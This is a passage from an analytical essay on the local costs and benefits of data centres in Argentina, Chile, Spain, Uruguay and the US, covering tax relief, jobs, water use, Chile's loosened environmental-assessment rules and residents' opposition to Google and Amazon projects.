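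OpenAI has promised to buy the computing capacity of Stargate Argentina, which a local company would build. Neuquén, a Patagonian province with a large shale gas industry, is one of the most likely locations. Water is already scarce there, and residents complain of spills and contamination from oil and gas. If the site ran on local gas, it would turn a natural resource into computing for a foreign customer, but that much processing would put it outside Gudynas's strict definition of extractivism.

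Spain is relevant to the comparison because it was a colonial power and now faces some of the same treatment. Residents of Cuarte, a village near Huesca, learned of Amazon's plans in February 2025 from letters about expropriating their land, including the plots their houses stand on. Amazon wanted to lay an underground power cable through the middle of the village.

### Jobs and taxes

Governments that court data centres usually promise jobs. An internal Amazon document from October 2021, which the Pulitzer Center obtained, listed no more than 20 staff at each of three data centres in Aragón. The sites were then still in testing, and Amazon says the figure is out of date but has not supplied a new one. Global Voices reports that most data centres need between a dozen and a few dozen people to run them.

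A $200 million site with 20 workers, each earning an assumed $30,000, would pay $600,000 a year in local wages, or 0.3% of the investment. Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years. Google promised thousands of jobs from a $17 billion campus in Georgia in *We're announcing new energy, infrastructure, and community investments in Columbia County, Georgia* (2026), but such totals usually include construction workers.

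Tax is the main benefit a data centre can bring its host region. Masley's best example is Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centres use about 905 million gallons of water a year and golf courses use 29 billion. He reports that data centres bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon as golf courses. Since golf courses use 32 times as much water, data centres pay about 1.6 times as much tax in total. This is a strong argument for data centres in a dry county that wants revenue.

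But it only works if the company pays the tax. Brazil has a special tax scheme for data centres, and Argentina's RIGI investment regime offers tax, customs and financial benefits. A government that exempted a $200 million site from a 1% property tax would give up $2 million a year, more than three times the wages in the example above. Customs relief may be worth even more, because most of a data centre's cost is computing equipment, which is usually imported.

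Tax relief sometimes brings in revenue from a company that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, which is the usual argument for it, but governments rarely know which companies would have come anyway. When neighbouring governments all offer the same relief, it stops influencing where companies build, and all of them lose revenue.

Gifts to the community can be a poor substitute for the services residents need. Microsoft placed a mobile classroom for computer lessons in La Esperanza, in a converted shipping container. Hortensia, who runs a taco stand beside it, told reporters that she hardly ever saw anyone go in and that the village would have been better off with a clinic.

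Whether a host region benefits overall depends mostly on the terms of the deal. A data centre that pays full tax, uses air cooling and covers the cost of its grid connection probably gives more than it takes. If a data centre pays little tax and other customers pay for its power lines, the region may end up worse off, however little water the data centre uses.

### Have governments rewritten their rules?

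The closest match with Gudynas's account of extractivism is in the spillover effects of changing national rules to suit one industry, rather than in water use. Chile seems to have changed its rules in this way for data centres.

Chile used to require an environmental assessment for any site that stored 80 tonnes or more of flammable material. Data centres keep diesel for emergency generators, and most of Chile's entered the assessment system for that reason. One did so because its backup tanks could hold 153 tonnes, according to an official file from the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, the environmental agency. Decree 17, published on 21 January 2026, raised the limit to 1,000 tonnes. It also exempted power lines of two kilometres or less; previously, voltage alone determined whether a line needed assessment. Roa Núñez reports in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar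 regulaciones* (2026) that companies have been choosing sites near substations.

Google's new plan for Cerrillos fits comfortably within the new limits:

| | Cerrillos plan | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel stored | 696 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Length of power line | 400 metres | None | 2 kilometres |

The project's 44 diesel generators have a combined capacity of 120 megawatts. Power stations of 3 megawatts or more need an environmental assessment, but the environmental agency decided that this rule doesn't cover backup equipment. On 16 October 2026 it ruled that the project needs no assessment.

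It is less certain that the government wrote the decree for data centres. In a petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a coalition of campaign groups and university law clinics argues that it did. They point out that the decree multiplied the storage limits by between 12 and 83 but left the limits for producing, disposing of and reusing such substances unchanged, and that data centres only store fuel. This is suggestive, but warehouses, depots and many factories also only store it. If the decree was meant for data centres, its extension to those businesses is a clear example of spillover, but if it wasn't, data centres merely benefited from a general relaxation.

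The old rule was also poorly targeted. It covered data centres because of the diesel they stored, so in principle one that pumped an aquifer dry could have escaped assessment by storing less fuel. Reforming the rule was reasonable. The better criticism is that the government removed this accidental check without replacing it with a rule designed for data centres, such as a limit on water or electricity use.

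The other countries offer weaker evidence of spillover. Brazil's tax scheme covers only data centres, and the simplified licence in Eldorado do Sul was for one project, so neither has spread to other industries. Aragón processes data centres under an existing procedure for projects of "general interest". Argentina is nearly the reverse case, because data centres can now use RIGI, a regime promoted mainly for mining, oil and gas. In Uruguay, the lawsuit over Google's water figures made it harder for the government to keep such information secret.

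### What opponents have won

Protest and lawsuits have had the clearest effect on water use. Google switched to air cooling in Cerrillos and Canelones, so the projects that made data centres' water use a scandal in Latin America will use almost no water for cooling. In Cerrillos, the town council and 13 residents withdrew their complaints after Google promised the change, but one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued alone and won the ruling.

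Public participation has fared much worse. In 2019 the authorities rejected a request for it because the request came too late, and the October 2026 decision removes the stage at which it would have happened. Two campaign groups, MOSACAT and OLCA, argue that Google's new project should be assessed because it has the same owner, land and budget as the one the court stopped. Their case is weaker than it was in 2024, because the court objected to the treatment of the aquifer and the new design doesn't pump from it. But nobody has publicly assessed the noise, the heat or the 120 megawatts of diesel generators at the site. In November 2026 the groups asked the regional government to pay for an independent study. Puente Alto, another municipality in greater Santiago, has asked the environmental agency whether a data centre planned there will be assessed, and its mayor said he didn't want a repeat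 of Cerrillos, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* (2026).

Elsewhere the gains have mostly been promises or partial concessions. Amazon promised to move the cable in Cuarte and says it has changed the route. In Huechuraba, in northern Santiago, residents opposed a line to Amazon's planned data centre that would put 24 pylons across the hill where they walk and run. An unfamiliar company had applied to build the line and withdrew a month later. The Pulitzer Center's reporters traced the land under the route to a business group that had also sold Amazon its site. At 3.5 kilometres, the line would still need an assessment under the new rules. Researchers told the reporters that, since Cerrillos, companies have become more careful and adapt their plans when they expect opposition. This can lead companies to improve their designs or to hide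 them better.

Opposition has grown in the United States as well. In June 2026 Google published water guidelines that it wants the whole industry to follow, including less water-intensive cooling in dry regions and a goal of returning more water than its data centres consume by 2030 (Axios, *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*, 2026). Latitude Media notes that Google had announced these practices before. ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water* reports that the company is building an air-cooled site in Wilbarger County, Texas, that will use water only for things like kitchens. But Texans also worry about electricity prices.

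Secrecy around data centres in the United States resembles that in Querétaro. Companies often negotiate through shell companies and make local officials sign confidentiality agreements, which they defend as a way to stop landowners raising prices. In 2022 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, fought the newspaper *The Oregonian* for months to avoid revealing how much water Google used there, calling the figure a trade secret. Google began publishing the water use of its individual data centres afterwards. Masley's argument that Cerrillos had little to fear depends on the figure for The Dalles, which the city had tried to keep from its own residents.
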